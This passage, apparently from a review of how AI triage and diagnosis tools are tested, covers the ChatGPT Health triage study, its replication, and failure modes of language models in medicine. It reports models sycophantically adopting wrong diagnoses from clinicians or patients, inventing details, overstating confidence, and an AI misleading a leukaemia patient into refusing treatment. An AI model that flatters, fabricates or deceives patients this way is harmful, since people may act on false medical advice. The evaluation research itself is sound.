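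Earlier researchers took their reference standard from one physician, several physicians, recordings of telephone triage or their own opinion. Under SCARF, two panels of physicians instead rate the cases independently and then discuss any disagreement until they reach consensus. It would be worth publishing the panels' initial ratings too, to show which cases have a debatable answer.

The result can also depend on who enters the case. When a checker asks about something the vignette doesn't mention, clinicians tend to answer from clinical judgement, while lay people may guess or ignore the question. Under SCARF, at least two people therefore enter every case into every tool. They enter only the symptoms in the vignette and choose "not sure" when it doesn't contain the answer. The tester records the advice that most of them received. If two people disagree, there is no majority, so in practice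 a tester needs three.

A majority vote can also hide dangerous advice. If a checker tells two of the three people entering an emergency case to go to hospital and tells the third to stay at home, the tester records "emergency" and the tool gets full credit. SCARF partly covers this by requiring testers to report how closely the people entering the cases agreed.

Tools and studies also divide urgency differently, so SCARF reduces their advice to three levels, which are emergency, non-emergency and self-care. Testers can check whether the result holds when they move "see a doctor within a day" from one level to another. They report accuracy overall and at each level, how often the advice was safe, how much the errors tend towards over-triage, and how fully the tool covered the cases.

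With a numbered scale, a tester can also measure the size of each error. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), a test on 112 psychiatric vignettes, rates urgency from 1 to 4 and subtracts the correct level from the chatbot's. The average difference can mislead because positive and negative errors cancel out. If a chatbot tells one emergency patient to stay at home (−3) and places three mild cases one level too high (+1 each), the average is zero. The researchers therefore also report the average size of the errors, ignoring the sign, which is 1.5 in this example, and count under-triaged emergencies separately.

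Testers can grade a conversational LLM on more than its advice about urgency. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) proposes scoring emergency triage tools on urgency, the questions they ask about risk, whether patients can understand them, and the summary they pass to a clinician. SCARF was designed around symptom checkers, and Kopka and Feufel leave open how to handle an LLM that gives different advice on the same case. They regard vignette tests as a first filter, to be followed by studies with users and then by clinical trials.

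### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), a team at Mount Sinai in New York, began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as lack of insurance, and whether a relative or friend played the symptoms down. They entered each variant in a new conversation and collected 960 responses in three days. According to the study log, the underlying model was GPT-5-mini with thinking switched on.

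ChatGPT Health was instructed to use only the information in the prompt and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now.

Three physicians on the team used clinical guidelines to set the reference standard. They worked independently and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring urgency levels. The main results come from the other half, which each had a single right answer.

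| Right answer | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at home | 4 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B, within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C, within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D, emergency room now | 2 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Over-triage of home-care cases was much more common without measurements (95% of responses) than with them (34%). Those cases cover only four problems: a sore throat, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. Rectal bleeding accounts for 31 of the 83 over-triaged responses. For that problem, suggesting a doctor's appointment within a few weeks counted as an error, though a fair number of doctors would probably suggest the same.

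The relative's remark playing down the symptoms had an effect only in vignettes where the physicians had accepted two answers. In those, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 13.3% of responses with the remark and 3.3% without it. The researchers say most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 out of 40. Only three of the 480 responses to these vignettes were less urgent than either acceptable answer, so the remark mostly moved ChatGPT Health from one acceptable answer to the other. In vignettes where the only right answer was C or D, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13% of the time with the remark and 18% without it, a difference well within chance.

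Ramaswamy and colleagues also had ChatGPT Health state its confidence, which averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. The difference disappeared once they adjusted for how hard each vignette was. Confidence ratings were no more informative in the psychiatric test, where the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

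### Thirty-three responses

Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), announced that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians judged to need emergency care. This figure, 52%, attracted most of the attention. It represents 33 of 64 responses, which came from 16 variants of each of only four vignettes. Two vignettes describe the same asthma attack, with and without measurements, and two describe the same diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone with too little insulin.

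The asthma case accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient, aged 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the patient can breathe out at only about 60% of their personal best rate, and their blood carbon dioxide is slightly high, which is a warning sign because breathing hard should lower it below normal. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned the carbon dioxide but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It chose C in 13 of 16 responses with the measurements and in 15 of 16 without them.

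The other five errors all came from the DKA vignette with blood results. ChatGPT Health identified early or mild DKA from the results but told the patient to be seen within 24 to 48 hours. Without the results, it told the patient to go to the emergency room all 16 times.

One of the journal's reviewers doubted that four vignettes could support the main claim. The reviewer also pointed out that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, since most of the variations barely changed the answers. In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses, although the team ran these cases more than two weeks later and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Pooling them with the original emergencies gives an under-triage rate of 17%. This rate depends just as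 much on which emergencies the team picked, so it is no better an estimate for emergencies in general.

The dissection vignette described sudden, severe, tearing chest pain that spread to the back. The man in the opening example had the same illness, but he typed only "chest pain", so the perfect score doesn't show what advice he would have received.

### The same vignettes in four formats

The reviewer had also asked the team to let the model answer in its own words. The team kept the letter answers because they make scoring reproducible, but listed the choice as a limitation. OpenAI raised a similar objection after publication, telling Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

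Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They took the 60 vignettes without the added remarks or obstacles and gave them to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received every vignette in four formats:

- the original prompt, answered with a letter;
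- a rewrite in a patient's words with the same facts, answered in free text;
- the original wording without the answer instructions, answered in free text;
- the patient's rewrite, answered with a letter and nothing else.

A physician compared the rewrites with the originals, and the researchers replaced eight that changed the content or urgency. Two LLMs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted each free-text answer into a letter.

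The format made little difference over all 60 vignettes. The models were right in 81.8% of responses to the original prompt, 78.7% with the patient's wording and free text, 80.6% with the original wording and free text, and 84.4% with the patient's wording and a letter. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same vignettes.

The differences were much larger on the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many responses sent the patient to the emergency room, with two numbers where the judges disagreed. It leaves out the original wording with free text, where under-triage was 35%.

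| | ChatGPT Health, all 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DKA with blood results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
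| **Under-triage** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

In the symptoms-only DKA case, for example, the models wrote in free text that this looked like DKA. They advised the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. No letter on the scale means "today", and the researchers had told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions, so the judges often chose C, which stands for 24 to 48 hours. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time. Across these four vignettes, every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was scored C.

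The result also depended on the judge. With the original wording and free text, the under-triage rate for the same 24 answers was 46% using one judge's letters and 25% using the other's. A tester who had used only one judge could not have known how much that choice affected the result.

The 50% for free text is close to the original 52%, but it comes from different errors. ChatGPT Health's mistakes were mostly about asthma, and it never under-triaged the DKA patient who reported only symptoms. That patient accounts for a large share of the free-text errors. These six models also missed the fewest emergencies in the original exam-style format, so that format did not make them look worse than the alternatives did.

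Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that about 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. In ordinary use the patient would reply and the advice might change, but the test stopped after one message. The researchers propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that testers can answer a model's questions before scoring its advice.

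### Why the first study pointed the other way

An earlier version of the paper contained only a smaller study, and its title attributed the failures to the format, "not model capability". For that study, LLMs wrote 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models were right in 63.6% of responses to exam-style prompts and 70.1% of responses to messages written like a patient's. Each model answered one asthma case 25 times in each format. When forced to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 sent the patient to the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three did so all 25 times. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

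Requiring a letter answer therefore seemed to cause the failure on the new scenarios, whereas on the original vignettes it mostly removed the failure. Fraile Navarro and colleagues attribute the reversal to three differences. First, the scenarios were new, and some of the patient messages left out measurements that the exam-style prompts included. Second, the researchers had removed the model's background instructions and the answer format at the same time. Third, much of the loss on the original vignettes came from converting cautious, conditional prose into a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer claim that natural conversation fixes the models' triage in general, and their new title attributes the problem to "not only" capability.

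The asthma result still holds for that case and those models. But a tester cannot correct for the format by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points, because the format raises scores for some cases and models and lowers them for others. Other instructions can also move scores in either direction. When the researchers replaced the plain request for a letter with instructions to reason like a frontline clinician and to distinguish how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see it, GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 86.7% to 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. The new figures come from a single run, so some of the change may be chance.

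### What the replication cannot show

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not retest ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where most of them work. They tested six other models through the interfaces that AI companies provide for programmers. A good result for GPT-5.4 does not show that ChatGPT Health would do as well, because ChatGPT Health adds its own instructions and settings to a model, and the model in the study log was not among the six.

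Comparing 17% with 52% also exaggerates the gap, because the 52% covers all 16 variants of each vignette, while the replication used only the basic one. ChatGPT Health got one of the four basic variants wrong (25%).

The extra variants can matter a good deal for some models. In their earlier study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the symptoms-only DKA prompt. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a relative's reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight with it. The remark hardly affected ChatGPT Health, which had chosen D in all 16.

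The researchers also generated a new answer for each format instead of scoring the same answer in several ways, so a difference between formats combines changes in the advice with changes in the scoring. This limitation, which they acknowledge, is the main reason the paper cannot establish that the format alone causes the failures.

Their case that the free-text advice was safe relies on one physician, who rated 20 of 23 sampled answers safe. This physician often disagreed with the original reference standard too, and did not consider the asthma attack an emergency. Ramaswamy's three physicians had agreed closely with one another, but they were on the same team and worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. The second independent panel that SCARF requires would have exposed the disagreement before anyone calculated an error rate.

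Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication, but their answers to the journal's reviewers address some of the same points. They argued that tidy vignettes give a model better information than real patients would, so a model was unlikely to make fewer errors in real use. The replication partly supports this, because the six models scored worst on emergencies when they received a patient's wording and answered freely. But the auditing physician considered the two answers of that kind in the sample appropriate, and a real patient could have answered the model's questions.

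### What survives of the warning

Two illnesses cannot represent all emergencies, so the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of them is unsupported. The asthma case with measurements is still concerning. On the original prompt, all six other models recommended the emergency room in both runs. ChatGPT Health chose C on the same prompt and in 13 of the 16 variants. The format was identical, so it cannot explain the difference. One can still dispute the reference standard, as the auditing physician did, but according to the guidelines that Ramaswamy and colleagues cite, these measurements are a sign that the patient's breathing may soon fail.

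The replication also does not challenge a finding about suicide risk. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line number, and Ramaswamy and colleagues checked when it appeared in seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For a patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the scenario included no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones, although normal blood tests do not make such a patient safer. The models in the replication had no banner to test, and the original researchers could record whether the banner appeared without converting prose into a letter.

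A second product also over-triaged mild cases. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, the platform for clinicians. Two of them had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. OpenEvidence under-triaged emergencies in 12.5% of responses, all to versions without measurements, and the relative's reassurance made no difference. But it over-triaged 68.0% of the home-care cases, close to ChatGPT Health's 65%. Both tests used the same four mild problems and the same reference standard, so a fault in the problems or the standard could have affected both results.

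OpenEvidence also declined to choose a level in 65 responses, all to mild or routine cases without measurements. Jia and colleagues excluded these responses when they calculated its accuracy as 71.3% on the vignettes with one right answer. Counting them as wrong would lower the accuracy to about 67%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 66%. Whether a refusal should count as wrong depends on what the patient does next, and neither test included patients.

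## How the tools go wrong and whether the user can see it

A tester can compare every piece of advice with a reference standard, but a user has only one answer and what they already know. Users can find some errors by reading the answer carefully, and others only by entering the case again in a different way. To catch the hardest errors, they need medical knowledge or a source that they have to look up.

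### Errors a careful reader can catch

An LLM generates its answer by continuing the text it receives, without a separate check on whether that text is true. If the notes on the man with chest pain mention a raised "serum dorvexin", a blood test that does not exist, the LLM may explain what a raised level means and adjust its list of diagnoses to fit.

*Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025) tested six LLMs on 300 vignettes, each containing one invented detail. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of answers, depending on the model and the instructions. The best model, GPT-4o, did so in 53% with its standard settings. *New model, old risks* reports 65% for GPT-5 in a similar test. Adding a cautionary instruction to the prompt reduced the rate to 23% for GPT-4o and to about 8% for GPT-5. GPT-5 can evidently treat most such details as doubtful, but it usually doesn't do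 so by default.

The user can see the invented test in both the question and the answer. A doctor who compares the answer with the patient's results will notice a mistyped value or a test that nobody ordered. If the mistake was already in the notes, she can still look up the unfamiliar name. Testers can also use invented names. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five LLMs 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. Any substantive explanation of the invented item had to be wrong, so they didn't need an expert panel to decide the right answer to those 45 questions.

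An LLM can also invent information that the user left out. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made up diagnoses in 18% of cases when the supporting image was missing. The Decoder describes a broader test of 200 questions about missing pictures, in which models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details in more than 60% of cases. Users will recognise the invention at once if they know that an upload failed, but if they assume it worked, they will see a plausible report on a scan.

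Sometimes the explanation contradicts the advice below it. ChatGPT Health mentioned the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide and still advised waiting a day or two. An LLM writes both, but no fixed rule derives one from the other. DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) points out that patients seeking urgent advice are likely to take the final instruction at face value. Those who reread the explanation have a fair chance of noticing the conflict if it calls the finding dangerous, but most patients won't know what a carbon dioxide reading means by itself.

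Users can also miss a warning in a long answer. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tests LLMs on real health questions that rest on a false assumption. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed the assumption, and in three of them that part made up 5% of the text or less, which is about one sentence in a 300-word answer. The rest of the answer may still give users the information they wanted for a dangerous plan.

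Checking an explanation for contradictions won't reveal that it is wrong if it is coherent. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on blood cancer cases and graded their written reasoning. The reasoning passed the threshold for high quality in 91% of evaluations, but mean accuracy was 56.3%. Many well-argued answers must therefore have been wrong or incomplete.

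### Errors that appear when the user asks again

If a doctor writes "I think this is a heart attack" before asking for a differential diagnosis, her guess becomes part of the text that the LLM continues. Training can strengthen the guess's influence, because developers tune LLMs on people's ratings of answers, and those ratings often favour agreement. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with the user "sycophancy".

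Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's list that lacked the correct diagnosis affected AI diagnoses of 61 NEJM cases. They tested eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version diagnosed each case alone and then again with the clinician's list, still under instructions to do its own analysis. With the clinician's list, the share of AI lists that included the correct diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning, and 1.7 to 4.4 for GPT-5 at higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro's results hardly changed.

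The misleading clinician also proposed next steps that experts had rated for potential harm. Even at its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 repeated 25.9% of the steps that could lead to a patient's death.

When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than when working alone. Lopez and colleagues attribute part of that gain to copying. They warn that clinicians may find copying hard to detect because their own ideas come back looking like independent analysis. To check for it, a clinician can start a new conversation, leave out her own diagnoses and compare the model's two lists.

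Patients can change a tool's diagnosis too. For *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,391 cases in the first person and gave them to nine models with thinking modes off. A simulated patient then insisted on a diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. When the patient's diagnosis was wrong but close to the right one, the models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, so it switched to some other diagnosis more often than to the patient's. Both models' accuracy fell by about 12 points on the exam-style cases.

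The same wrong suggestion misleads models more when it seems to come from a clinician. In *ROUNDS* (2026), the models saw all the clinical evidence before they received a wrong diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to either a clinician or a lay person. On one set of skin cases, average accuracy was 34.1% with the clinician's advice and 61.0% with the lay person's. When GPT-5-mini replaced a right answer with a wrong one after a clinician's suggestion, the new answer matched the suggestion 87.9% of the time. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-4o was more likely to follow a wrong answer from a more senior physician, although it still corrected the physician in most cases.

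A model tuned for medicine isn't necessarily harder to mislead. Manoranjan and colleagues found that MedGemma-27B changed its leading diagnosis less often than Gemma-3-27B, the general model it is based on. When the patient's guess was close, MedGemma-27B changed its diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations and Gemma-3-27B in 79.2%. But the University of Nebraska Medical Center summarises a study in which 20 models received 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, and the medically tuned models did consistently worse than the general ones.

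An LLM's answer can also change with details irrelevant to the right advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 consultations in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the recommendations, such as an added item of medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, but performance dropped less for clinical tools that search the medical literature than for general LLMs.

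A related kind of instability appeared in Manoranjan and colleagues' control condition, where the simulated patient asked only neutral follow-up questions. By the end, GPT-5.6 Luna had abandoned 19.5% of the leading diagnoses to which it had first given its highest confidence rating. For seven of the other eight models, the figure was at most 11.4%. A user who asks only once can't see this instability. If a second answer differs from the first, the user can't tell from that which is right, but the case needs more thought. Two matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model may have made the same mistake twice.

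Advice can also vary with a patient's race, gender or sexuality, because the training text associates these labels with particular illnesses and treatments. *New model, old risks* tested this by changing only the label and keeping the clinical details constant. GPT-5 assigned higher urgency and less advanced testing to several historically marginalised groups. It recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

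A test like this shows that the advice differs, but not which version is right. Testers need cases with known answers to find out whether a tool is less accurate for some patients. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent difference between male and female patients across 21 LLMs, but it used only 29 vignettes, too few to rule out a modest one. A user can't see such a difference in the answer for a single patient. A doctor could remove the label and ask again, but age and sex often matter to the diagnosis, and a pattern shows up only over many cases, so detecting it is mainly a job for testers.

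### Errors that need outside knowledge

An LLM tends to favour conditions that often accompany a patient's findings in its training text, so its list of possible diagnoses may leave out a rare but deadly one, such as aortic dissection. A second attempt may leave it out again. Wu and colleagues write that an incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

In the study's main comparison of 20 LLMs and four clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions of actions, such as tests, treatment or follow-up, rather than diagnoses missing from a list. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance in GPT-5.2, with an LLM judge giving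 it an average score of 1.13 for harm from omissions and 0.09 for harm from wrong advice.

Whether models more often omit decisions or get them wrong depends on the task. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) covers 30 models, and omissions were more common than errors in all but Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which the rates were nearly equal. During the work-up, the models omitted 33.4% of decisions and got 0.3% wrong. At the diagnosis stage, they omitted 11.3% and got 15.4% wrong.

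Rao and colleagues come closer to measuring missing diagnoses. They had the models choose every plausible diagnosis for each vignette, and the failure rate was often above 80%. But an answer counted as a failure if it missed or added even one diagnosis, and the researchers had left the optional reasoning settings off, so the rate of dangerous omissions must be lower. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Diagnosis, Urgency Triage*, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 recognised the warning signs in about 38 of 40 vignettes of eye emergencies, although those signs were already in the text.

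*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that reviewers in a primary care setting in Africa found major gaps in reasoning or misleading information in 1.6% of the system's outputs. One output left out a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. The pain suggests appendicitis, but a pregnancy outside the womb can cause the same pain, and a reader who didn't know this would find nothing in such an answer to alert them to the omission.

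Users may also need to check citations outside the tool. An LLM can produce a convincing reference to a paper that does not exist, but a search will usually reveal this within a minute. It can also cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim. The user has to read the paper to discover this, and know enough to judge whether its patients resemble the patient being diagnosed.

Manoranjan and colleagues describe the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. In 2025 an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. The AI had cited a real study but misdescribed it. His son got opinions from two of the doctors who wrote the study, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

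Wu and colleagues tested four clinical tools that draw on published sources but did not evaluate the citations, so their benchmark gives no rate for this failure. Allaf and Ozcan checked citations against PubMed and CrossRef, two databases of publications. They also separated errors by severity, because a clinician who acts on a fabricated treatment protocol may do more harm than one who acts on a fabricated citation. To measure how often cited papers exist and support the claims, a tester has to sample the claims and have someone read the papers.

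### Why stated confidence needs checking

Users could cope with many of these errors if a tool's stated confidence fell whenever the tool was likely to be wrong. A calibration curve shows how far they can rely on that happening. Testers group the tool's answers by stated confidence, then plot stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers in each group on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated tool, the points lie on the diagonal.

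Suppose an LLM gives 300 diagnoses at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 0 points |
| 70% | 100 | 62 | 8 points |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points |

When the tool reports 90% confidence, a user would expect ten wrong diagnoses in a hundred but gets thirty. The gap between the tool's confidence and its accuracy averages only about 9 points, but it is widest where users are most likely to believe the tool.

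Testers also need enough answers to judge calibration. A perfectly calibrated tool that gives ten answers at 90% confidence will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance, but chance is not a plausible explanation for getting only 70 right out of 100. Once users know the calibration curve, they can learn to read "90%" as 70%, as long as the tool and the kind of patient stay the same. This correction doesn't help them tell the 70 right answers from the 30 wrong ones.

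Current LLMs often report nearly the same confidence in every answer. When Manoranjan and colleagues had nine models rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, almost every leading diagnosis received a 4 or a 5. For six of the models, the researchers also measured internal certainty from the probabilities assigned to words, and the ratings were high regardless of it. Initial accuracy on the harder of the two case sets was so low that the researchers left it out of their main results, so many of the high ratings must have gone to wrong diagnoses.

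The confidence ratings were somewhat informative, because every model abandoned diagnoses it had rated 5 less often than those it had rated lower. But when the patient only expressed doubt, MedGemma-27B still abandoned 26.7% of the diagnoses it had rated 5, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 93.5%. These figures measure how often the models abandoned confident diagnoses, not how often those diagnoses were correct, so they cannot be used to plot a calibration curve.

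*DiagLink* (2026) offers a small counterexample. The system combines an LLM with a knowledge graph, a structured network of medical facts, and displays a relative likelihood score for each diagnosis. In a test on 12 cases, the 17 correct diagnoses had an average score of 66.8, significantly higher than the average for the 19 incorrect ones. The scores therefore helped to distinguish correct from incorrect diagnoses in this test, but only a larger one could show whether they are also calibrated.

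### How older tools failed

Users of older tools could see some failures while entering the case. DXplain, for example, has a fixed vocabulary, so a doctor who wants to record a "tearing" pain may have to choose a vaguer term or leave the detail out, but she knows what the program did not receive. With an LLM, users can't see which details influenced the answer.

Symptom checkers with fixed questions have a similar weakness. The man with chest pain had no option to report that the pain went through to his back. He could notice that the checker had never asked about this, but he might not realise that it mattered.

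An older tool cannot list a disease that its developers never entered, and the user can't tell from the output that the disease is missing. But the developers can publish a list of the diseases the tool covers, so anyone can check whether it includes dissection. They can also trace some errors to a particular entry, as with the dissection that DXplain missed. An LLM has no comparable list or entry to inspect, so testers have to infer its gaps from its answers.

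### Failures, signs and checks

| Failure | What the user sees | Check that would reveal it | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detail accepted | The detail appears in both the question and the answer | Compare the answer with the patient's record and look up unfamiliar names | Careful reading, sometimes a search |
| Missing image described | A plausible description | Confirm that the tool received the image | Careful reading |
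| Explanation contradicts advice | A danger sign above a recommendation to wait | Reread the reasons after the recommendation | Careful reading; medical knowledge if the sign is only a number |
| Agreement with the user's guess | The user's own idea, presented as analysis | Ask in a new conversation without the guess | A second answer |
| Answer changes with wording | Nothing unusual in a single answer | Reword the case and ask again | A second answer |
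| Different or worse advice for some patient groups | Nothing unusual in a single answer | Change only the patient's label; use cases with known answers to measure accuracy | Many cases |
| Dangerous diagnosis left out | A list that looks complete | Compare it with an independent list of diagnoses not to miss | Outside knowledge |
| Citation does not support the claim | A normal-looking reference | Find the paper and read it | Outside knowledge |
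| Overstated confidence | A high number or rating | Plot a calibration curve | Many cases with known answers |
| Older tool lacks a term | The tool rejects the term or offers a vaguer one | Compare what went in with the patient's findings | Careful reading |
| Older tool follows a fixed question path | No question about one of the symptoms | List the symptoms first and see which never came up | Careful reading |
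| Older tool lacks a disease | A list that looks complete | Consult the developer's list of diseases | Outside knowledge |

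## Designing a test of whether users can tell right advice from wrong

Users could catch many of these errors, but a test needs to measure how often they do. The tester gives people a mixture of right and wrong advice and scores the decisions they make with it. The tester has to choose when users see the advice, who receives the wrong advice, and whom to compare the users with. The comparison matters most because, without results from people who had no tool, the tester often can't tell whether the tool helped or harmed anyone.

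### Answering before and after the advice

In the most common design, users read a case and give an answer, see the tool's advice, and then keep or change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice, 20 of which used this design. The first answer shows what the user thought before seeing the advice.

Asking users to answer before they see the advice could make a tool look less influential than it is, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. In real life, many people never commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and those who do may stick to their first answer. Showing the advice together with the case avoids this problem, but then the tester can't tell what the user would have answered alone. A tester can also randomise whether the advice comes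 before or after the user's answer. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial in which AI gave a first opinion in one group and a second opinion in another, and both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources.

Users give their first answer without the tool, but that answer can't fully replace a control group, because people sometimes change their minds simply from looking at a case twice. To separate this effect from the tool's influence, some users have to look again without the tool, preferably with whatever they would normally consult.

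*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial with such a group. The researchers randomised 84 physicians into two groups, measured how well each group diagnosed without help, and then gave one a rare-disease LLM called RaDaR and the other an ordinary internet search. Physicians with RaDaR reached 49.4% accuracy, significantly higher than the search group's. Both groups got a second attempt, so reconsidering the cases can't by itself explain the difference. The researchers also recorded confidence. Their exploratory analysis suggests that RaDaR may have a drawback, because wrong diagnoses more often came with high confidence.

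### Assigning wrong advice at random

A tester can instead randomise users to receive either right advice or advice with seeded errors. The groups then differ only by chance and by the advice, so a difference in their accuracy shows the effect of wrong advice compared with right advice. Randomising case by case is better still, so that every case appears with right advice for some users and wrong advice for others. Otherwise the wrong advice may fall on the hardest cases.

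To show whether wrong advice does harm, a test needs a group of doctors with no tool as well as the groups given right and wrong advice. Suppose doctors correctly diagnose 80% of cases with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. If similar doctors without a tool would have diagnosed 80%, the wrong advice caused the whole 30-point gap by lowering accuracy. If they would have diagnosed 50%, the right advice caused it by raising accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a study of 223 health professionals that included a no-tool baseline, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy below it.

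Testers may also want to know whether people treat AI advice differently from a colleague's. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A tester who had used only the AI label might have blamed automation for a weakness that applies to advice in general.

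### A run of right advice before the errors

Participants who see wrong advice in the first few minutes will probably be on guard for the rest of the session, so some researchers start with only right advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

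Showing radiologists a run of mammograms with right suggestions before any with wrong ones imitates the experience of a doctor who has used a tool for weeks without noticing a mistake, which is when automation bias seems most likely. But this design can't show that the run of right advice caused the later over-reliance unless another group sees errors from the start. Radiologists also get tired or learn the task as they go, and both affect how they read later cases. Comparing their readings of mammograms with right and wrong suggestions doesn't show how well they would have read the same mammograms without the tool.

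### How often and how plausibly the advice should be wrong

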